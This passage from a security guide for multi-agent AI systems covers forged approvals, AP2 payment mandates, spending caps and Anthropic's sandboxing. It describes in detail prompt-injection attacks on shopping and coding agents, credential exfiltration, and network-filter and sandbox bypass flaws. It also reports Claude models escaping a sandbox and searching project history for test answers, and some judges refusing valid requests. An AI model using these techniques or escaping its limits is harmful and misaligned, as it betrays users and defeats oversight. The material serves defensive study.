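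The type of signature affects how easily an attacker can get the key. Safin and colleagues used HMAC, in which the same secret creates and checks signatures, so an attacker could steal it from either the signer or the Executor. With public-key signatures, the Executor needs only a public key, which can check approvals but can't create them.

An operator can also require more than one signature. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the example of a $100 expense claim that needs signatures from any two of three approvers. They define the authority cut as the smallest number of approvers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim through:

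```text
authority cut = size of the smallest group of approvers
                who can authorise the action together
```

To forge an approval, an attacker must compromise at least two approvers for the expense claim, but only one key in a system that relies on a single key. If an attacker had a 10% chance of compromising each approver, independently of the others, a single-signature rule would fail 10% of the time and a two-of-three rule would fail 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

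Most of this gain depends on independence. Three copies of one model reading the same forged document aren't independent approvers, even if each has its own key. Requiring an extra signature can also make agents too cautious. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often models requested the action when the proof of approval was invalid. Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1% of trials, Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool checked the proofs itself and refused all these requests, as its design guarantees. But in a separate test with Llama alone, the tool accepted every false claim once enough approvers were compromised to produce a valid proof.

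Telling a model that an approval is authentic doesn't help it judge whether the claim is true. In another test, authenticated approvals made Claude and Nemotron 33–42 percentage points more likely to choose the action when the claim was false, and the increase was similar when it was true. The models couldn't distinguish the two cases because they read identical text in both.

### Results that follow from the design

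The design of the experiment by Safin and colleagues guaranteed its 100% Judgment Bypass Rate, because the attack replaced the Validator. The rate therefore doesn't measure how easily an attacker could fool the model. The experiment does show what happens if one succeeds, which is useful for designing the rest of the system.

The zero for unsafe actions is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the main runs, the policy check copied the labels that Safin and colleagues used to score the trials. It therefore contained the right answer to every task, and the zero shows only that the Executor followed the check. They acknowledge this and repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of the resources each type of action may access. This second policy did not use the labels, but its decisions matched them on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe action ran. However, the same group wrote both the tasks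 and the policy. To get the same result, a company would first have to write a policy that covers its own cases as completely.

With the protections on, the poisoned system ran every safe task and none of the unsafe ones. It did better with a Validator that approved everything than with a real one that had read a forged approval. This was possible because the action and the resources alone determined whether each task was safe, so the Validator's judgment wasn't needed.

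The policy has to check for a manager's approval when a refund exceeds $100, but the experiment includes no such task. If the deciding agent in the refund service held the key for signing approvals, an attacker who controlled that agent could sign an approval for a $900 refund, and the policy check would accept it. The key should therefore belong to the manager or to the system that records the manager's decision.

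The hijacking attack is an even weaker test of the protections, since it caused no unsafe action when they were off. The forged approval was so conspicuous that it made the Validator suspicious. Safin and colleagues expect that a more plausible forgery could be more effective. The attack still got about half of the legitimate tasks blocked, which might satisfy an attacker who wanted to disrupt a business.

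It is also unclear how much these results depend on having multiple agents. Yang and colleagues examined 21 evaluations of attacks that could also have been tried on a single agent, and found that only six included a single-agent comparison. Safin and colleagues don't include one either. A single compromised agent with the signing key and database access could presumably have done the same damage, and the same policy check would have stopped it.

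The position of the check is the part of the design that carries over best to other systems. The check comes after all the agents and doesn't read the documents they retrieve, so disguising a forgery better doesn't help an attacker get past it. Yang and colleagues warn that protecting one step doesn't close every route to the same harm. Here, another route could be a different program that writes directly to the database.

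### Removing forged approvals from the text

The policy check couldn't recover safe tasks that the Validator wrongly blocked, so Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same Gemma model between the Researcher and the Validator. It is prompted to look for claims that another agent has already reviewed or approved the task, that a stated confidence or authority is settled fact, or that further oversight is unnecessary. It removes those claims and leaves the rest of the text. It can't approve or block anything.

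| Agent hijacking, protections on | Without Observer | With Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Judgment Bypass Rate | 0% | 4.2% |
| Unsafe Action Rate | 0% | 0% |

The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% (53 of 108 trials) to 7.4% (8 of 108). The first figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.1% to 70.0%, but the improvement is still large. This is good evidence that a prompted model can keep a system useful under attack, which the fixed checks in this experiment could not do.

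The Observer also had a small drawback. Without it, the Validator rejected every unsafe task, apparently because the forged approvals made it suspicious of nearly everything. Once the Observer removed the forged approvals, the Validator approved unsafe tasks in 3 of 72 trials (4.2%), and the policy check blocked all three. These count as bypasses because the measure includes any unsafe task the Validator approves during a hijacking attack. Safin and colleagues describe them as errors of judgement, so "bypass" is a little misleading here.

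The Observer found the forged claim in 97.2% of the hijacked trials. In a separate test on 120 documents, half of them clean, it made no mistakes and assigned full confidence to every verdict. This mostly reflects how obvious the forgeries were, and nobody adapted the attack to evade the Observer. Still, a missed forgery would matter less here than in a system that relies on its detector for security, because the Observer cannot authorise anything.

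A filter like this would probably also remove a genuine approval mentioned in a document. That would be acceptable in the refund service, since the gateway ignores such mentions.

### Approvals that lose their caveat

An unsupported approval can also reach the last agent without anyone forging it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when a message describes an approval as unverified and a later summary drops that word. He wrote 40 risky actions that would be fine with proper authorisation, including a $480 refund, and asked model judges whether to allow them.

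Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions when the note marked the authorisation as unverified, and 60% when the note simply said the action was authorised. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 48% to 99.5%. Other models, such as Mistral-7B, approved nearly all the risky actions even with the warning.

Ordinary software caused the same loss when Hu passed notes marked with a warning through one model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage. Three judges then approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 0–5% when the warning was intact. However, the intact warning also led the judges to refuse 47–100% of safe requests, whereas they refused none without it. As with the Validator and the forged approvals, a few words about authorisation changed how willing the judges were to approve both risky and safe requests.

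A better summariser kept the warning in 98% of cases, yet two of the judges still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and moved the warning to the end. Telling the judges to reject unverified claims solved the problem for two models, made it worse for a third and caused a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Most of the models were small, and current ones may do better.

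Anthropic warns of a related design mistake in multi-agent systems. A sub-agent, which does part of the work for a main agent, can protect the main agent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than the original material because they came from inside the system, an attacker who influences the sub-agent gains that extra trust. The main agent may then treat an outsider's claim as a report from another agent in the system, as the coordinating agents did in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues.

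Hu recommends that software keep the verification status as a separate field attached to the claim, much like a provenance label, though he hasn't built or tested such a system. In the refund service, the mail agent's message might contain this:

```json
{ "order_id": "A-1042",
  "amount": 900,
  "approval_claimed": true,
  "approval_verified": false }
```

Only the program that checks the company's records could set the last field to true, and the gateway would read that field instead of the summary.

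## Limits on payments and other transactions

A request can bypass a gateway, for example through a forgotten script that also issues refunds. Some designers therefore put a last check in the payment system or the database, since every refund has to go through there, no matter which agent requested it or how.

A check this late usually receives only an amount, a payee and perhaps a signature, without the conversation that led to the request. That is enough to enforce a spending limit, but not to determine whether a purchase was sensible.

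The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to purchases made by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards.

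### What AP2's mandates contain

A mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary deterministic code to do all the checking. It defines five roles, and one company may play several:

- The Shopping Agent finds products and assembles the purchase.
- The Trusted Surface is a screen, with no language model behind it, where the user reads and approves a mandate.
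- The Credential Provider holds the user's payment methods and releases a credential for one purchase.
- The Merchant sells the goods and signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
- The Merchant Payment Processor charges the payment method.

A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each has an open form, which sets limits before anyone knows the exact purchase, and a closed form for one specific purchase.

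| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | User | Merchant |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | User if present, otherwise agent | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits on amount, payee, payment method and date | User | Credential Provider, card network, processor |
| Closed Payment | Exact amount, payee and payment method, and the same hash | User if present, otherwise agent | Credential Provider, card network, processor |

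AP2 lets verifiers accept a mandate signed either with the user's own key or by an agent provider on a trusted list. Agent providers are companies that sign for users who have approved a mandate on screen. A merchant that accepts a provider's signature relies on the provider to have shown the user the correct mandate.

If the user is present, the agent assembles the cart and gets the merchant's signed checkout. The Trusted Surface then shows the final purchase, and the user approves both closed mandates. No open mandate is needed because the user has seen the actual price and items.

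### Buying a $199 pair of shoes while the user is away

The example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of limited-edition gold shoes with a limit of $200. With the user absent, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They allow one pair of these shoes in women's size 9, from one named merchant, for at most $200.
2. The user approves them on the Trusted Surface and leaves. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other program can use it, and expires after an hour.
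3. The agent asks the merchant for a checkout and receives one for $199, signed by the merchant.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates containing the hash of that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The Credential Provider compares the payment with the $200 limit and the list of payees, then releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant compares the checkout with the one it signed and with the allowed items. The processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout and charges the card.

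The merchant can also require the user to return and confirm, for example if the request doesn't identify an exact product. After the payment, the merchant and the processor issue signed receipts that refer to the closed mandates.

Several kinds of tampering would fail, though for different reasons:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone raises the price to $249 after the merchant signs | Refused, because the signature and hash no longer match |
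| The merchant signs a new checkout for $249 | Refused, because it exceeds $200 |
| Someone uses the payment for a different checkout | Refused, because the hashes differ |
| Another program presents the open mandates | Refused, because it lacks the agent's key |
| The agent pays $199 for shoes that another shop sells for $150 | Allowed |

In the second row, every signature is valid, and only the user's limit stops the purchase. In the last row, the agent makes a poor choice within its limits, and the mandates do not record that a cheaper offer existed.

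This mandate names one product and one merchant, so the agent has little room to choose badly. If the mandate listed ten acceptable pairs from five merchants, the agent could pick the worst pair at the highest price and still pass every check.

### Ten refunds of $90

The refund service's $100 limit applies to each call, not to the total. An attacker who can't get a $900 refund approved could therefore request ten refunds of $90.

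A daily cap would stop this, but it requires a shared record of what the company has already paid out. If each of three payment agents kept its own total against a $500 cap, together they could pay out $1,500.

Even a shared record can fail when two agents use it at once. Suppose the company has refunded $420 today and two agents each want to refund $80.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded total |
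|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $420 | | $420 |
| 2 | | Reads $420 | $420 |
| 3 | Finds that $500 is within the cap and pays $80 | | $420 |
| 4 | | Finds that $500 is within the cap and pays $80 | $420 |
| 5 | Writes $500 | | $500 |
| 6 | | Writes $500 | $500 |

The company has now refunded $580, but its records show $500. The error comes from the gap between reading the total and updating it, not from anything either agent did wrong. An attacker could exploit this gap by sending many requests at once.

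The usual remedy is an atomic reservation, which checks the cap and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. In a database, it can be one command:

```sql
UPDATE daily_refunds
SET reserved = reserved + 80
WHERE day = '2026-10-07'
  AND reserved + 80 <= 500;
```

The database makes the second request wait until the first has finished. By then the total is $500, so the condition fails, no row changes, and the program refuses the second refund. The program sends money only after a successful reservation. If the payment system rejects the refund, the program releases the reservation.

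Sometimes a program doesn't receive confirmation of whether a payment went through, for instance because the connection failed before the reply arrived. Trying again could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the program sends an idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended payment, with the first request and every retry. The payment system stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns that result instead of processing the payment again.

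The key should come from the company's record of the refund, not from the model. If an agent made up a new key for each retry, the payment system couldn't recognize the retries as duplicates. The key also shouldn't consist only of the order number and amount, because a customer might be owed two separate $30 refunds on one order.

Caps and idempotency keys address different problems. Idempotency keys don't stop ten fraudulent refunds that each have a different key, and a cap doesn't stop a duplicate payment that fits under it. An attacker who uses up a daily cap also blocks legitimate refunds for the rest of the day. Even when a cap works, it only limits losses, and a cap of $500 a day still allows $15,000 in losses over 30 days.

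### AP2's own running total

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user set limits on repeated purchases, for example one payment a month for a year with a total budget of $1,000. To check the budget, a verifier adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under that mandate. After approving the payment, the verifier updates the total.

The rule doesn't require the check and the update to happen in one step, so a careless implementation could make the same mistake as the two refund agents. Each budget also applies to only one mandate, so a user who signs two mandates with $1,000 budgets has authorised $2,000.

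Units are another likely source of errors. Payment amounts in AP2 are in cents, so $199 appears as 19900. The documentation gives 1000.00 as an example budget, without a unit. A program that compared the two numbers directly would refuse a $199 payment under a $1,000 budget.

For purchases without a recurrence rule, an AP2 agent is not supposed to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to stop an agent from making several purchases with one mandate, but it relies on the agent following the rule, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A Credential Provider would be safer keeping its own record of used mandates.

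*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of reuse among 48 threats to AP2. It rates the severity at 6.3 out of 10 when one agent reuses a mandate repeatedly and 6.7 when several agents use it at once.

### Tests on AP2's reference code

Early tests suggested that attackers would target the agent's choices instead of the signatures. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect prompt injection changed the agent's ranking of products every time, and direct injection exposed another account's data in 20% of cases. The study was small, with ten trials of a single shopping task.

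Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested the unmodified reference code for version 0.2. (They use the names of AP2's original mandates, which PayPal lists as Intent, Cart and Payment.) In their tests, a malicious merchant controlled the text of its product listings but none of the software or keys. The merchant tried three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
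|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the agent to fetch another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Getting the agent to alter the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| Steering the agent to a costlier product with a factual claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in AP2's sample agents, and its successor, 3.1, are both small, cheap models. The rates also reflect some effort by the attacker. Louck and colleagues improved the attack's wording over three rounds, which raised the success rate from 32% to 90% for fetching payment methods and from 14% to 56% for altering the cart.

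AP2's mandates can't prevent the payment-method leak, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists. The leak exposes a description of a card, such as its last four digits, but not the full number. The Credential Provider could stop the leak with an ordinary access check that ties each lookup to the logged-in user.

The steering attack influences the agent's reasoning without giving it an instruction it could refuse. For example, the listing might claim that the cheaper product is out of stock, which leads the agent to choose the expensive one. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%, and it succeeded more than 60% of the time on two pricier Pro models. It worked in 41.1% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. A better model can therefore help a great deal, but merchants and payment companies don't choose the models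 their customers use.

The tests used the sample agent for purchases made with the shopper present, but no real shoppers took part. A shopper reading the final checkout might notice an extra item or an altered price, but would have a harder time noticing the steering attack, because the screen would show a real product at its real price.

### Which bad purchases the limits stop

The sample agent for users who are present sets no constraints, while the one for absent users sets a list of payees and a limit on the amount. Louck and colleagues applied those two constraints to corrupted purchases produced by 27 models.

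| What the merchant achieved | Purchases | List of payees | Amount limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to another account | 634 | Rejects all | |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | | Rejects all |
| Extra item added, same total | 597 | | Accepts all |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | | Rejects all if the limit is tight |

These are good results for two simple rules, though they come from replaying recorded purchases, not from testing the second agent live. AP2 also has a constraint on the items in a checkout, but Louck and colleagues didn't apply it here. That constraint requires quantities to match the mandate exactly, so it should reject an extra item listed on its own line.

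The last row depends on how the user sets the limit. A tight limit stops the merchant from selling a more expensive product, but it may also stop the agent from buying anything if the price goes up by a few dollars.

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds three checks. The agent can no longer specify which user's payment methods to look up. A program compares the cart with a record of the listing the agent saw. The user has to confirm the choice if the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. The first two checks stopped the attacks they were designed for and blocked no legitimate purchases.

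They accepted all 68 carts from successful steering attacks, as expected, since those carts matched the listing. The confirmation rule flagged all 68. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product without a stated budget, but none of the 8 with one. Louck and colleagues claim that stating a budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems doubtful when the budget is generous. If a user sets a limit of $200 and a merchant steers the agent from a $120 pair of shoes to a $190 pair, a rule that treats the budget as approval would allow the purchase without asking for confirmation.

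Louck and colleagues reported the payment-method leak to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer. When they wrote their paper in September 2026, the leak still worked on the current reference code, and Google was still reviewing their findings on steering.

### When the limit itself is wrong

A limit protects the user only if it matches what the user wanted. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for at most $50, but the mandate allows a payment of up to $80 to any payee.

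The agent in this demonstration is a group of smaller agents, one of which compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. An update to that agent's prompt now lets it accept deviations that seem justified. The merchant then justifies the extra $30 in its text as headroom for the checkout. The Trusted Surface shows the $80 limit with this explanation, and the user approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid and every constraint is met.

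Aviv and colleagues recommend replacing the prompt rule with a deterministic one. The Trusted Surface should also show the exact maximum, clearly indicate when any payee is allowed, and reject a maximum above the user's stated limit. That check requires someone to record the $50 limit before the agent can reinterpret it.

The researchers rated eight of their 48 threats as high-risk and covered all eight in five demonstrations. Another demonstration makes the agent accept an imitation of AP2 that supports only version 0.1, which lacks the newer defences against replayed mandates. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built their own. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't give success rates. Eight independent raters scored samples of the threats and reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 cases, so the risk ratings appear fairly consistent.

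### Signed writes to a database

A company can apply the same principle to its own records. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent that must sign every change it makes to a database. A program in front of the database checks the signature before committing the change.

Each agent signs the rows it writes with its own key, which stays inside a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. The signatures identify which agent wrote each row, which is hard to determine when agents share one database login. A separate program rechecks the signatures of stored rows. If an intruder changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and the program raises an alert.

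The sample audit program checks each row separately, so it would miss a deleted row and accept an exact copy of a valid one. A hash chain like the one in Microsoft's log would reveal most deletions, and a unique number for each refund would reveal copies.

An agent that an attacker has tricked into refunding $10,000 can still sign the request correctly, since a signature proves who sent a request but not whether it is permitted. Saboo and Dong use a gateway to check the amount. Their demonstration uses a crude rule that blocks any update to an order unless the text of the command contains "149.00", the price in the example. This rule would block a legitimate $80 refund, and it could allow a refund of the wrong amount if "149.00" appeared elsewhere in the command. A real system would look up the order's total and compare it numerically with the refund amount.

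An AP2 mandate includes the user's limit, so a merchant or payment company that has never dealt with the user can check that limit. A signed write to a company's own database doesn't have to include one, because the company can keep its limits in the gateway or in the database's own rules.

### Payments nobody can take back

AP2's first version focused on card payments, which cardholders can usually dispute, so the money from a bad purchase may be recoverable. AP2's roadmap includes instant bank transfers and digital currencies, and its code samples already include purchases through x402, a cryptocurrency payment protocol from Coinbase. These payments are generally much harder to reverse, so a check that runs after the money has moved can only document the loss. Operators therefore have more reason to set low limits or to wait before sending a large amount.

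In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what the user approved and what each company received. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes, but the evidence is meant to help payment networks apply their own liability rules. Louck and colleagues describe Mastercard's Verifiable Intent similarly, as proof of what a user authorised. They say it helps settle disputes but can't prevent a bad payment.

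This evidence could work against a user whose agent was misled. The records would show a valid signature, a $200 limit and a $190 purchase, but not the merchant's false claim about stock. To contest the charge, the user would need a copy of the listing as the agent saw it. Aviv and colleagues point out a related gap in marketplaces, where the signed records may name the marketplace but not the seller who set the terms.

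Many harmful actions, such as leaking the customer list, are not transactions. A company can limit how many emails an agent sends in a day, much as it limits refunds, but one email is enough to leak the list. The company also can't undo the leak as it can release a reservation, because it can't make the recipients forget what they read.

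## Network and file limits beneath the gateway: Anthropic's products

A company has to stop a leak before the data leaves. A gateway can do this for the emails and messages that agents send through tools. It is much less reliable for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because a program can open files and network connections without making another tool call.

Suppose the refund company adds a fourth agent, which analyses complaints by writing short scripts. The gateway receives a call like this:

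```json
{ "name": "run_command",
  "arguments": { "command": "python complaints.py" } }
```

Nothing in the command looks dangerous, so a sensible policy would allow it. But the agent wrote the script a minute earlier, and the script may do more than count complaints. It could send the customer list to an outside server. If the payment system's password is on the same machine, the script could also issue a refund without going through the $100 check. A model judge could read the script first, but it would have to predict the effect of any other programs the script starts.

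The alternative is to limit the program while it runs. A program can open a file or a connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the request. Claude Code's permission rules check a command's text before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, limits in the operating system hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". They also apply to every program the command starts.

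In May 2026, Anthropic described how it applies such limits in three products, and what went wrong. The limits are meant to contain harm from careless or malicious users, from outside attackers and from the model itself. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. A file that the agent can't reach is safe in all these cases.

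### Three products and three boundaries

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What that code can reach | Typical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | Anyone using the chat |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, in an operating-system sandbox if the user turns it on | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved network addresses | Software developer |
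| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen, approved network addresses | Office worker |

A container is a group of processes that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. The container behind claude.ai uses gVisor, an established tool that adds another layer between those processes and the server's kernel. No code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers separate. This is the safest of the three designs for the user but the least capable, because the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's files.

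A coding agent is of little use without those files, so Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. Anthropic expects developers to understand most of the commands they are asked to approve. Office workers who use Cowork can't be expected to do the same, so Anthropic gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

### What the Claude Code sandbox covers

Approval fatigue set in within weeks of Claude Code's release, and in October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox built on Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains.

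Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's private keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and so gain network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, which should reduce approval fatigue. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

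The sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands, so the agent's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed a setting. Microsoft's toolkit has a similar weakness when no policy is loaded.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user or the auto mode classifier decides whether to allow the retry, and a standing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. Administrators can turn retries off and make Claude Code refuse to start without a working sandbox. Both settings seem essential for a company that relies on the sandbox for security.

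Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the shell sandbox is not enough on its own for unattended work and recommends isolating all of Claude Code, using a container, a virtual machine or the same sandbox technology applied to the entire program. A virtual machine, which has its own kernel, is the strongest of these. A sandboxed command shares the computer's kernel, and Anthropic warns that a kernel flaw could in theory let the command escape.

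### A virtual machine and its costs

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork's virtual machine contains the folders the user has selected and a settings folder, and the user's other files are invisible from inside it. The user's passwords stay outside, and the virtual machine receives only a token with limited rights for that session, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login. A user can let the agent read a folder, change its contents without deleting anything, or change and delete its contents. An agent that goes wrong can still ruin the files in any folder it may write to.

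In the first version, the whole agent, including the loop that calls the model, ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. Claude Code does have such a program, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

Under this stricter design, Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach.

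That is convincing for scripts but less so for tools. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they had been hard to audit and tended to break after updates. Some could never have run inside it because they needed to work with other programs on the computer. The local servers now have the same freedom as other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit. A company still needs a gateway for these servers, or a short list of tools it trusts.

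Cowork's virtual machine also hides activity from the endpoint detection and response (EDR) programs that many companies use to monitor what runs on employees' computers. These programs can detect the virtual machine as a single process but can't inspect its contents. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company whose compliance rules require live monitoring may be unable to use Cowork, even though the isolation makes it safer in other respects.

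### A theft requested by the user

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, the attack worked in 24 of 25 runs. An employee received an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and contained a prompt for Claude. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in general, but it does show that one convincing email can be enough. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions and concludes that only limits in the environment work in this situation. Egress control would have blocked the transfer, and file limits would have prevented access to the credentials.

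Claude Code's default limits would have depended partly on the deceived employee. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read credential files unless someone has listed them as protected. When a command tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code usually asks the user, who in this case already believed the request was legitimate. A strict setting refuses unknown domains without asking. Operators can also have Claude Code give commands a placeholder instead of a real credential. The proxy inserts the real one only in requests to chosen destinations, so a thief couldn't use a stolen placeholder.

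After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### An approved address and the wrong account

Cowork's network filter has to allow connections to Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use this connection to steal files. A document with hidden instructions leads Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, without Cowork asking the user for approval. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list, and it didn't check whose account would receive the data.

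The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also extracted customer records through Opus 4.5, so a more robust model was not enough to fix the problem. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic's fix ties each request to the session:

```text
Before: allow a request to Anthropic's API if
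            the address is on the list

After:  allow a request to Anthropic's API if
            the address is on the list
            and the request carries this session's own token
```

The new check runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers couldn't do it, because they can't distinguish Cowork's uploads from those of any other customer's program.

Anthropic's first lesson is that allowing an agent to connect to a destination also lets it use every function offered there. Anthropic had previously treated its list of allowed destinations as a set of safe places to connect to. The same problem arises with any large service. An operator might allow GitHub so that an agent can download code, and the agent could then use GitHub to publish the customer list. If the refund company allowed its script-writing agent to connect to the payment system, the agent could use everything that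 system offers, including functions unrelated to refunds.

It is safer to grant the agent access to individual functions. The cloud version of Claude Code does this for Git, the tool developers use to store and share versions of their code. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned branch, and then attaches the real credential. The proxy is in effect a gateway for network traffic, and someone has to write one for every service that needs it.

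A malicious program in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed addresses, because by default the sandbox's proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic if an operator needs a stronger guarantee. Such a proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so the operator has to protect it well.

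### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A project folder can contain settings for Claude Code, including hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. Claude Code used to read these settings at startup, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. If a developer opened a stranger's project just to review it, the stranger's commands could therefore run before the developer answered.

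Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in project settings that let attackers run commands and steal API credentials. The sandbox would not have stopped a malicious hook, because hooks run outside it with the user's full access.

Anthropic now delays reading and running a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder. This protection works only if Claude Code correctly recognises which folders the user has accepted. NVD (2026), the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, records a later flaw that let a malicious project pass for a folder the user already trusted. It affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, and Anthropic fixed it in the next version.

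Anthropic expects similar trouble with agents' memory. If an injected instruction gets into a file that an agent reads at the start of every session, the agent will keep encountering it long after the user has closed the original document. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this when the file is in a folder the agent may write to. Anthropic suggests checking such files with classifiers at startup, which would again make part of the defence depend on a model.

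### Established components and custom ones

Anthropic's second lesson is to be wary of software it wrote itself. The hypervisors that run its virtual machines held up, as did gVisor and seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process can make. But Anthropic's own filter allowed the uploads to an attacker's account.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two more flaws that fit the pattern, both in Claude Code's network filter. In one, which Anthropic fixed in November 2025, a setting meant to block all traffic allowed all of it. In the other, the filter and the operating system could interpret the same hostname differently, so the filter might approve one host while the computer connected to another. This second flaw lasted from the sandbox's release on 20 October 2025 until, by Anthropic's account, 31 March 2026.

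Both flaws seem to have been present at release, when Anthropic claimed that the sandbox fully isolated even a successful prompt injection. Its documentation now says that sandboxing reduces risk but isn't a complete boundary. Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, objected that Anthropic hadn't warned users about either flaw. A team affected by the first would not have known that its network limits were off. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second flaw before Guan's report.

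An established component can also fail because of how a developer configures it. OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists a case involving bubblewrap in which Claude Code's configuration protected an important settings file only if the file already existed at startup. If it didn't, malicious code in the sandbox could create it and gain full access the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic has since fixed this as well.

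The evidence for this lesson comes from one company and a handful of flaws, but it agrees with ordinary security experience. Established tools have been through years of attacks and repairs. However, no standard hypervisor can check whose Anthropic account an upload is going to, so Anthropic repaired its custom filter by adding another custom proxy. A company that has to write custom code can at least keep it small enough to test thoroughly, which was one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor.

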